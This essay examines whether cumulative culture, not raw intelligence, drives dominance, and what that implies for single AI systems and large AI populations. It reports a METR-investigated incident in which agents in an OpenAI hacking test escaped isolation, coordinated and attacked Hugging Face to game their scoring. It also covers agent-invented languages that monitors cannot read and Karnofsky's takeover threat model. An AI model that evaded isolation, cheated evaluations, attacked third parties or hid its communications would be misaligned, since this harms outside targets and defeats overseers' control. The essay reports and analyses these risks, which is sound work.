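Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. He can also coordinate with other people through banks, instant messaging and the internet, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace estimates that human-level intelligence by itself achieves a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

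Grace doubts that intelligence brings great power, even among people who share the same knowledge. By one rough estimate, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Someone twice as clever as anyone else could buy more of the technology available to everyone, but not technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace therefore thinks that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman machine to design better weapons alone is wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

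Income is a weak measure here because it records what people earn within an economy and is little evidence of who could overturn one. The atomic bomb is a better example, since it gave its owners military power and no individual could have built it alone.

Grace's objection applies mainly to the idea that one AI system, or a few, could take over soon after passing the human level. She does not conclude that AI is harmless. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from the written record and at coordinating with one another. If so, they may be better placed to compete with humans under the culture explanation than under the intelligence explanation.

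### Chollet and Yudkowsky

AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, had already used culture to argue against a sudden takeoff in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his view, a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and their tools, so engineers could not increase intelligence without limit by improving the brain alone. Children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence, he writes, and a clever person 10,000 years ago had no writing and knew perhaps fewer than 5,000 words. He expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would achieve no more than a smart contemporary human. Otherwise, he argues, people with very high IQs would already be solving the world's outstanding problems.

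Eliezer Yudkowsky answered within days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example is the board game Go. Human skill at Go comes from cumulative culture, preserved in recorded games and passed on by masters. Even a very talented person who reinvented the game alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from those records, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far stronger than any human in three days of playing against itself.

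AlphaGo Zero belongs to the first kind of system, which the culture explanation predicts will stay weak. It succeeded because Go has complete rules, a computer can play games very quickly, and each game ends in a clear win or loss. Under these conditions, one system can evidently outdo centuries of culture. The wheel experiment had some of the same advantages on a smaller scale. Preparing cassava safely is very different, because the harm from a mistake may take years to appear and a computer cannot simulate that harm without already knowing the chemistry.

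Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and more general problems. He points out that human civilisation also taught itself, with no outside teacher. But people took hundreds of thousands of years to do it, and they had to test their ideas in the real world, which was slow and dangerous.

He has a stronger reply to the argument about people with high IQs. All humans have much the same kind of brain, and Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. Someone who looked only at the cleverest chimpanzees could conclude by the same reasoning that no human would ever walk on the Moon. He also thinks feral children are poor evidence, because human children almost always grow up among other people and so natural selection did not favor an ability to develop alone. An engineer might still design a mind with that ability.

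Chollet's comparison with "a hairless ape" raised in the jungle fails because an AI does not have to start cut off from human culture. Yudkowsky asks why it could not "eat the Internet", and developers of large language models have since trained their systems on much of its text.

### Adding up human minds

If human power comes from collective brains, a single AI would seem to need the strength of a whole society to compete with one. Grace makes a related point about corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do things that no individual can. They have not taken control of the future, so she suspects that the usual argument for AI risk proves too much.

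Nate Soares of MIRI said in a brief Twitter reply that people cannot be combined into a superintelligent corporation. A company can do far more work than one employee, but each insight still has to occur to somebody, and employees have to explain their ideas to one another in words. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes an example that supports this. In a game billed as Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players.

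Chess suits Soares's point because people cannot divide up the work of finding a good move. They could divide up much of the Manhattan Project, and its 100,000 workers achieved more than any one genius could have. Grace recognises this difference in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but none can solve problems of difficulty 10. Human society as a whole cannot solve problems of difficulty 10 either, so the first AI to do so surpasses all of humanity while only slightly surpassing its best mathematician.

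Adding people helps little with problems that they cannot divide among themselves. If ability follows a normal distribution, the ablest of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the ablest of eight billion about 6.4. Multiplying the population by eight million therefore only doubles the ablest person's lead over the mean. On work that people can divide, the same increase supplies eight million times as much labour.

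Whether one system could outdo a society therefore depends on the task. It might do so fairly soon in mathematics or code-breaking, where a single insight can settle a question. Building an industry or winning a war requires a great deal of ordinary work as well as insight.

### Large models as cultural technologies

Some social scientists think it is a mistake to compare present AI with a competing mind. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A price, for example, compresses a great deal of information about costs and wants into one number, which buyers can act on without understanding how the product is made. On this view, a large model compresses a huge body of human writing and lets users rearrange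 it, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues think large AI models lack the abilities of humans and other animals to act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise these as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They add that imitation would be pointless if nobody ever innovated. They allow that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, but do not expect developers to achieve this by making current designs larger. They also expect large AI models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data.

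Their view still allows AI to be important, since print and bureaucracy transformed societies. It also allows for discovery, because a model trained on material from many fields might reveal connections that no individual has noticed. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the article's four authors, restated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They focus on language models and say that this downplays scientific uses of AI such as protein folding.

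The cultural-technology view fits the culture explanation closely, because it holds that an AI's power comes from what people have accumulated. Researchers can test this view by giving models problems whose answers nobody has published. If the models mostly summarise and rearrange, they should do badly.

### Discoveries in 2026

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, tried this with calculations that physicists had finished but never released. Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that each problem would take a leading human about a day. In about May 2026, a frontier model got Raju's first problem wrong. By September the leading models could solve about 60% of the problems, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. Its final score was 49 out of 50, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026),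 and it also found hidden errors in several of the human solutions. The average problem cost less than $3 in computing.

These calculations were new to the models, but physicists already knew how to do them. The mathematical results go further. OpenAI sent a committee of five outside experts an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a computer checked it.

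The committee kept the proof private while it examined what the proof established. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid but not whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's first version of the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

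That complaint supports part of the cultural-technology view, since even this result extended what people had built. But human discoveries also extend earlier work, and nobody concludes that Newton and Darwin only summarised their predecessors. An AI that proves what no mathematician had managed to prove has added to human knowledge, even if its proof builds on other people's work.

The attack on HAWK required much less human and machine effort. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure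 strength in bits, so halving it from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide an attacker's work by about 18 billion billion.

The HAWK case is probably the best recent evidence that a single system, with very little help, can get ahead of a community of specialists. It also fits an exception Grace allows, that one capable mind can make a large difference where few people are working on a problem. But human cryptographers developed the scheme and the general methods of attacking such schemes, and the researcher's part in the work makes it hard to say how well the model would have done alone.

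These results count heavily against the expectation that large models would fail on anything novel. They are weaker evidence on whether such models are agents with purposes of their own, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose the targets, and a system can make discoveries while pursuing goals that someone else gave it. Farrell and Shalizi could therefore be right about whether these models have their own purposes even if they are wrong about whether the models can make discoveries.

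The discoveries are concentrated in fields where someone can check an answer quickly. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with code for the proof-checking program Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and a computer checked about 17 million lines of proof. A proof checker helps an AI system in some of the same ways that the rules of Go helped AlphaGo Zero.

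Physics has no such checker for its deepest questions. Huxiu puts physics about six to twelve months behind mathematics and reports that AI has not yet made a discovery that physicists recognise as major. A researcher has used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new theory of quantum gravity, but no experiment or computer can currently show whether it is right.

### How quickly others can copy an advance

A new discovery gives a decisive strategic advantage only if others cannot catch up in time to resist. Gorillas could not read human books, use human tools or, as Hanson said of chimpanzees, copy human innovations. People can read what an AI writes, use its tools and copy its innovations. They have the same written knowledge the system learned from, and once someone publishes a result, they can learn from that too. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic described the attack.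 The Yang–Mills committee has released all the material it received from OpenAI, so other researchers can now build on it.

People competing with an AI will also have AI tools of their own, so Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target". An art program from 2022 would have been much faster than any artist in 2015, but not much faster than an artist using similar software. She thinks built-in abilities matter most for small, quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator.

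One reader replied that two AIs should beat an AI paired with a human, because the human slows things down. This will probably become true of more and more tasks. But a slow partner can still help by catching errors. In the Yang–Mills case, five people noticed that a theorem was weaker than OpenAI had announced, even though it had passed its computer check.

A second Millennium Prize problem shows how narrow a lead can be. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents of an unreleased model for 88 hours, so this was not the work of one system alone. Around the same time, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, published computer-checkable work on related problems, according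 to The Next Web. Buckmaster told Scientific American that two others, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba, deserve the credit for the key ideas. As with calculus and the telephone, several people were close to the result once the necessary ideas were available.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had help from AI themselves, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that they had put all their drafts into Codex. He does not know whether OpenAI trained its model on the drafts, and he accuses nobody. OpenAI says its researchers and agents had not seen the work in advance. Even if nothing improper happened, people who rely on a rival's AI may have to show the rival what they are doing, which weakens the protection those tools offer.

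Rival developers can copy abilities as well as results, though with a delay. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the strongest public ones. Lags of that length are common in the history of strategic technologies. How much they matter depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If ability doubles every *T* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's advantage is

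2^(L/T).

The leader is 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind if ability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress speeds up, a lag that is harmless now could therefore become dangerous without getting longer. The leading models went from missing the first problem on Raju's test to solving nearly all of his problems in about five months, which gives some idea of the present pace.

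The public lag also leaves out systems that developers keep to themselves. The Next Web describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI announced that proof to reporters before publishing it. Others can learn from a published proof, but they cannot copy an unreleased model or study a weakness that its discoverer keeps secret. If Anthropic had wanted to exploit HAWK after governments and banks had adopted it, keeping the weakness secret would have been far more useful than reporting it.

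Grace expects most AI work to reach the public because its owners will sell it, just as a household sells its labour and buys what others make instead of building a private stock of technology. That is reasonable for ordinary commerce, but a government preparing for war, or an AI that wanted control, would have a strong reason to keep its best discoveries private.

### What the written record leaves out

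Franklin's men starved despite having a library, while Amundsen survived by learning from the Netsilik. An AI trained on text can draw on far more written knowledge than Franklin's men could, but people have never written down some of what they know.

Grace notes that people also inherit information through habits, customs and direct instruction. Some of it is built into objects. The owner of a factory benefits from everything its designers worked out, even if no one could write it all down. A system that had read every book about factories would not have that benefit unless it controlled a factory. Grace thinks AI systems could probably acquire such information too if people gave them the same opportunities humans have. An AI could watch skilled workers or ask them questions, much as Amundsen did. Gaps in the written record therefore make an AI depend on people's cooperation for a while,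 rather than permanently limiting what it can know.

Experiments are a more lasting constraint, because faster thinking does not make cells grow or metals corrode any sooner. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on waiting for results. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

The table sets *k* at 1,000.

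| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 48 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster. By this formula, they would spend about 98% of their time thinking. That figure is more plausible for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, than for medicine, where a trial may last years. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a better scientist could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them.

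Soares thinks that gaining some enormous powers mainly takes thought. His example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an agent able to design proteins for any purpose could build its own biology and would no longer need most of what the human economy produces. The ribosome proves that such machinery is possible, but it came from a very long process of trial and error, so it is not evidence that a mind could design something comparable with few experiments. The agent would also depend on people to supply a laboratory until its first attempts succeeded.

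Access to laboratories, money and computers depends on one's position in society. Grace points out that what a person can do with modern technology varies enormously according to whether they are employed, listened to, paid, a citizen or the president. AI systems do not start with legal rights or property, and people have reason to distrust them. A system can become very productive without becoming rich if its owners receive the income from its work. Anthropic paid about $100,000 for the HAWK attack, and OpenAI supplied the computers for the Navier–Stokes proof.

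These barriers restrain an AI acting against its owners much more than they restrain the owners. A company or government with the best system already has money, staff and legal authority, and it could add the system's discoveries to them. An AI without its owner's support would have to steal resources or persuade people to provide them. Grace thinks persuasion would remain a danger even if AI systems owned nothing and could not vote, because people might hand over power willingly.

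## What the culture explanation implies for a population of AI systems

Most of the limits on a single AI system also apply to every human. Nobody could build an atomic bomb alone, and few people could feed themselves for long without knowledge that others worked out. If humans came to dominate other species by pooling what they knew, an AI population may be a more serious rival to humans than a single AI system. An AI population is a group of AI systems, or copies of one system, that run at once and can exchange what they learn.

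According to Henrich, a collective brain improves with more minds, better connections between them and more accurate copying. Software has an advantage in all three. A person takes about 20 years to raise and educate, but anyone with a trained model's files and enough hardware can quickly start another copy, which has everything the original learned in training.

### Patel's question to Henrich

In their interview, Patel suggested to Henrich that AIs might gain as large an advantage over humans in learning from others as humans gained over other primates. AIs would not have to teach their young or explain themselves in words, and each could in effect meet all the others at once. People might then be in the position of the isolated Tasmanians. Patel was asking about future systems that could do anything a person can do on a computer, not about the models of 2025.

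Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain" but said he had no strong opinions, and he named several sources of innovation that an AI population might lack. Many innovations began when somebody copied a technique wrongly and got something better, and others came from chance meetings. He mentioned research that tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Weather, war, recessions and disease also constantly disrupt human societies, bringing new information and new problems. A population that was too uniform, with too little noise from outside, might stop innovating.

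He added that some of the most important human innovations were institutions. In his work, he argues that one branch of Christianity broke up Europe's large kin groups into small monogamous families, which changed how European societies worked. He was not sure that an AI would have thought of this.

Patel replied that AIs might be better at that kind of experiment. A company today cannot copy the culture of a successful rival, and it often loses its own as people leave. If the staff were AIs, someone could copy a whole team a thousand times, give each copy a different problem, and try many other ways of organising the work. Henrich found this interesting but worried about copying too faithfully, since a team that works well now may work badly in ten years, when conditions have changed. He said that keeping many variants could fix that.

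Some of what Henrich fears losing is easy to supply. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so copies given the same task already produce different answers. Shocks that hit human customers would also affect the AIs working for them. Differences in outlook are harder to produce, because copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

### Sharing weights and sharing sentences

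Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument from how these networks store knowledge. A network learns by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. Two copies can train on different parts of the internet and then average their weights, so each benefits from what the other learned. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, while copies of a network transfer trillions. He concludes that AIs are billions of times better than people at sharing information. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, the figure is millions.

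His own rates imply a factor of at least 100 billion, but none of these figures measures how much faster AIs would learn from each other, because they compare how many bits are sent, not how useful those bits are. Telling a participant in the wheel experiment to keep the weights near the hub would have taken about one sentence and might have spared them all five attempts. A trillion small adjustments to a network could contain less useful information than that sentence.

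Averaging also requires copies with the same design, and in practice it works best when their weights are still similar. So the AI systems that can share fastest are the ones most alike, which is the uniformity that Henrich worries about. Averaging is also mainly a training technique. While working, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) mostly exchange text, much as people do, but faster.

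Hinton also points out that a person's knowledge dies with the person, but a network survives the destruction of its hardware as long as somebody has stored its weights. An AI population with good backups would not lose a technique the way the Polar Inuit lost the kayak.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has estimated how large such a population could be. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can do arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that trained the system could therefore run it for

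10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Whoever trained it could spend the same amount again on running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which could bring their number into the billions. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that tens or hundreds of billions of them would do most of the world's thinking even if none was cleverer than a person.

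The AI populations that developers have described so far are much smaller than Karnofsky's. The roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem did about as much work as one agent would do in 100 years. Karnofsky's population would do about three million times that much work in a year.

His figure is also a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so an error in either throws it off by the same factor. If one copy takes ten times as much computing to run, the population falls to about 30 million. If human-level AI takes a thousandth as much computing to train and the same amount to run, the population is about 300,000. If training took less computing, human-level AI would therefore arrive sooner but with fewer copies at the start. Even 300,000 skilled workers would be more than twice the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

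### Copies as learners

Henrich's equation can give a rough idea of how much such numbers would help. The table applies it to a population of 10,000 AI copies, with invented values for α (the typical learner's loss in copying) and β (the variation among learners).

| Case | α | β | Different attempts | Learners needed to break even | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying as poor as in the human example | 8 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,670 | +1.79 |
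| Half the loss, same variation | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | 31 | +5.79 |
| Half the loss, half the variation | 4 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,670 | +0.89 |
| Half the loss, but most copies err alike | 4 | 1 | 20 | 31 | −0.43 |
| Perfect copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More accurate copying can reduce the number of learners needed to maintain a skill, from 1,670 to 31 in the second row, but only if less is lost in copying while learners still vary as much as before. If it halves both the loss and the variation, the break-even number stays the same and progress slows, and if copying is perfect, the skill neither declines nor improves.

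In the fourth row, the 10,000 copies are so alike that they produce only 20 distinct attempts. Henrich's model depends on the best of *N* different attempts, so *N* is 20 here. Skill declines because that is fewer than the 31 learners needed to maintain it.

A real AI population could avoid the decline by keeping the old version and discarding any attempt that was worse. Henrich's model leaves out this possibility because people cannot save a copy of a master archer. An AI population with good records would risk stagnation more than loss of skill. To keep improving, it would need varied attempts and a reliable way to recognise a better one.

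### Kasparov against the World

Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World tested what a very large group can do when its members have to agree on one answer. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part over four months, and the World made whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky discusses the game in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* when he considers the returns on population, or how much a group gains from additional minds, and he takes it as a sign that adding more brains can be a poor substitute for having a better one.

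But the World made Kasparov work very hard, and it played far better than its average member could have. He also admitted reading its online discussion, so he knew what his opponents were considering. The voting may also have handicapped the World, because the best analyst's vote counted the same as a casual player's. Henrich's equation instead assumes that everyone can find the best example and learn from it.

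*When Agents Disagree* (2026) makes the same point about teams of language models. It models a team that produces several candidate answers and then chooses one. If the choice is no better than random, the best team size is one, because adding weaker members lowers the average. When another model judges the answers, larger teams do better, but each new member adds less than the one before.

One reason for diminishing returns is that the members make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *N* agents' answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

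N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.1, thirty agents are worth about eight, and no number of agents can be worth more than ten. At 0.5 the ceiling is two.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in teams of up to 30 agents that answered questions, read one another's answers and then revised their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one agent. On mathematical word problems, debating teams never exceeded the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents. Teams whose agents did not see one another's answers reached about 6, so discussion had made the debating agents more alike.

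The agents improved, but apparently not because of what the others told them. Reconsidering their own answers raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the result with debate was within three points of that. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different developers raised the upper limit on accuracy.

Most of these models were small, and agreement among agents is not a problem when their answers are correct. But the agents also tended to miss the same questions, and adding more copies would not fix that. Short questions are also a hard test for a team because there is little work to divide. Ten thousand agents could be much more useful exploring different parts of a proof than voting on one answer.

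### Whether improvements accumulate

A group can also improve over time if its members learn from one another's best work. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a small system to do this from four different language models. Each model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and the other three checked them. A solution entered the shared memory only if all three accepted it and it ranked well for qualities such as clarity. The models then trained on that memory and started another round.

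Average scores on four benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and the weaker models gained the most. But models that trained alone with the best rival method also improved a great deal. The social system beat that method by only 2.9 to 6.5 points, which is a better measure of what the group contributed.

Peer checking mattered most. The four models averaged about 41.5% at the start and 54.8% with the full system. They averaged 49.6% without the shared memory and 37.8% without peer checking, so learning from unchecked work left them worse than when they started.

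This result supports Henrich's concern about uniformity, because checkers are useful only if they make different mistakes. If each checker misses a flaw 20% of the time, three independent checkers will all miss it 0.8% of the time, but three that make the same mistakes will still miss it 20% of the time. Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster than groups of similar models and reached a higher level. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well because its answers are clearly right or wrong, whereas three models could easily agree on a cassava recipe that slowly poisoned people.

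Researchers have also looked for the beginnings of culture among AI agents. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to agents that could not have constructed them alone. Experiments published in 2024 similarly showed bumblebees and chimpanzees learning behaviors they could not have worked out alone, but researchers had to devise those behaviors. The AI agents invented the languages themselves, although they had already learned from an enormous amount of human language.

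*TerraLingua* (2026) puts agents in a simulated world where they can leave behind objects for others to use. The agents built on earlier creations and set up institutions when environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could think about, and shared objects reinforced one another. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. This agrees with Henrich's remark about shocks and suggests that having many connected agents is not enough to start cumulative culture.

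### Conventions and cooperation

A population that invents things might still be unable to act together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested the simplest kind of coordination, agreeing on a name. In each trial, the program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as the name. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see only their own last five rounds and were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

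Populations built on each of the four models tested still settled on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. Often, one letter won more than chance would explain. With two letters available, agents that at first chose evenly began to favour one by their third round, and the population usually settled on it. A developer who tested one agent at a time would therefore have missed the group's preference.

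The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to get the rest to switch. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. In the most easily swayed population, a few such agents, or a person who controlled them, could change what the whole group did.

Critics objected that such results look the same as data leakage, in which the models repeat the outcomes of experiments described in their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this objection. Leakage could explain why the agents tried to match each other, but it is harder to see how it would explain the range from 2% to 67%, which the earlier experiments with people did not show. Even if a population of models agrees only because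 its members were trained on the same text, it has still reached agreement.

Matching letters is easy because no agent gains by refusing. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that used a donor game, in which a player can give up something so that another player gains more. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers on strategy. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. These models are now old, and the study could not rule out that new agents drifted towards certain strategies whether or not those strategies had succeeded.

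Newer models have not removed the problem. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where each player does better by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all players are selfish. When users could see which agents earned the most and copy them, large groups ended up mostly selfish, with low earnings, in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games. The players were anonymous and could not change their strategies during a game, so the tests left out the reputations and punishments that people use to deal with cheats.

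Henrich thinks useful recipes also spread because people copy those who are successful. In these games, copying the successful spread behavior that benefited the individual at the group's expense. Fast and accurate copying would only spread such behavior sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

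The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Together they reached milestones that no single agent could have reached, often because some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gain information for the rest. This is the opposite of what happened in the selfish games and close to what a collective brain requires.

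This is only one incident, and the agents had unusually good reasons to help one another. Many had similar tasks and faced the same scoring system, so a trick that worked for one would probably work for others. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse much of the evidence.

Although uniformity slows an AI population's discoveries, it could make the population better at acting together. Agents that reason alike are poor at catching each other's mistakes, but they can easily recognise a common interest and follow the same plan.

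The investigators could also read most of the messages, much as Kasparov read the World's discussion. People would lose that advantage if agents switched to their own language, and *GlossoGen* mentions the risk of languages that nobody can monitor.

### Dominance without a common plan

Human history suggests that a population can dominate others without its members agreeing on anything. Patel recounts genetic findings that several human species lived across Eurasia 70,000 years ago, and that one group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Near East then began to spread. Neanderthals and the other species disappeared, apart from the genes they left through interbreeding. Nobody could have planned this, since it took many generations and the spreading people were divided. Henrich describes human prehistory as repeated expansions and collapses rather than "one giant long march to victory".

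Each human group only had to take land for itself. Fighting between groups did not protect other animals, because whoever won still hunted and later farmed. The same could happen with AI. Suppose 100 rival companies, all run by AIs, each buy another 0.1% of the world's electricity supply every year. After five years they would together hold half of it, though none would have more than 0.5%. No company would have a decisive strategic advantage, but people would have lost much of their control over an essential resource.

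This possibility weakens the common reassurance that many companies and governments will have AI and so will keep each other in check. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power among owners does not help if the AIs have different goals from humans and coordinate against them. In that case, he argues, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Human dominance over other animals suggests that rival AIs might displace people even without coordinating, if they kept the gains for themselves.

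Numbers alone do not bring control, though. Livestock and pets together weigh more than people but do not dominate them, because people decide which animals breed. Developers and customers similarly decide which AI models to copy, and they own the hardware. Gorillas had no such power over early humans, who found food and raised children without depending on them.

AI systems also work inside institutions that humans run. A company can take away an agent's access, retrain it or replace it with a rival's model, and a court can hold the company responsible for what the agent does. As long as people keep the proceeds and can stop the systems, an AI population adds to its owners' power. If one company or government owned and controlled most of the copies, that owner would hold the advantage.

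But working inside human institutions also gives AIs access that early humans never had to gorilla society. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because doing so is profitable, including in senior decisions and in running robots and weapons. He thinks AIs that wanted control could behave well while their numbers grew, and could recruit people to rent property and servers for them. He argues that switching off a large population of AIs might no longer be practical once they had a secure base.

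He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. The attack on Hugging Face does not establish this. Rivalry between humans makes his account of access more plausible. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they had their own reasons to defeat the Aztecs. A company or government losing to a competitor may likewise give its AIs more authority than it would otherwise think safe, and its competitor may then feel it has to do the same.
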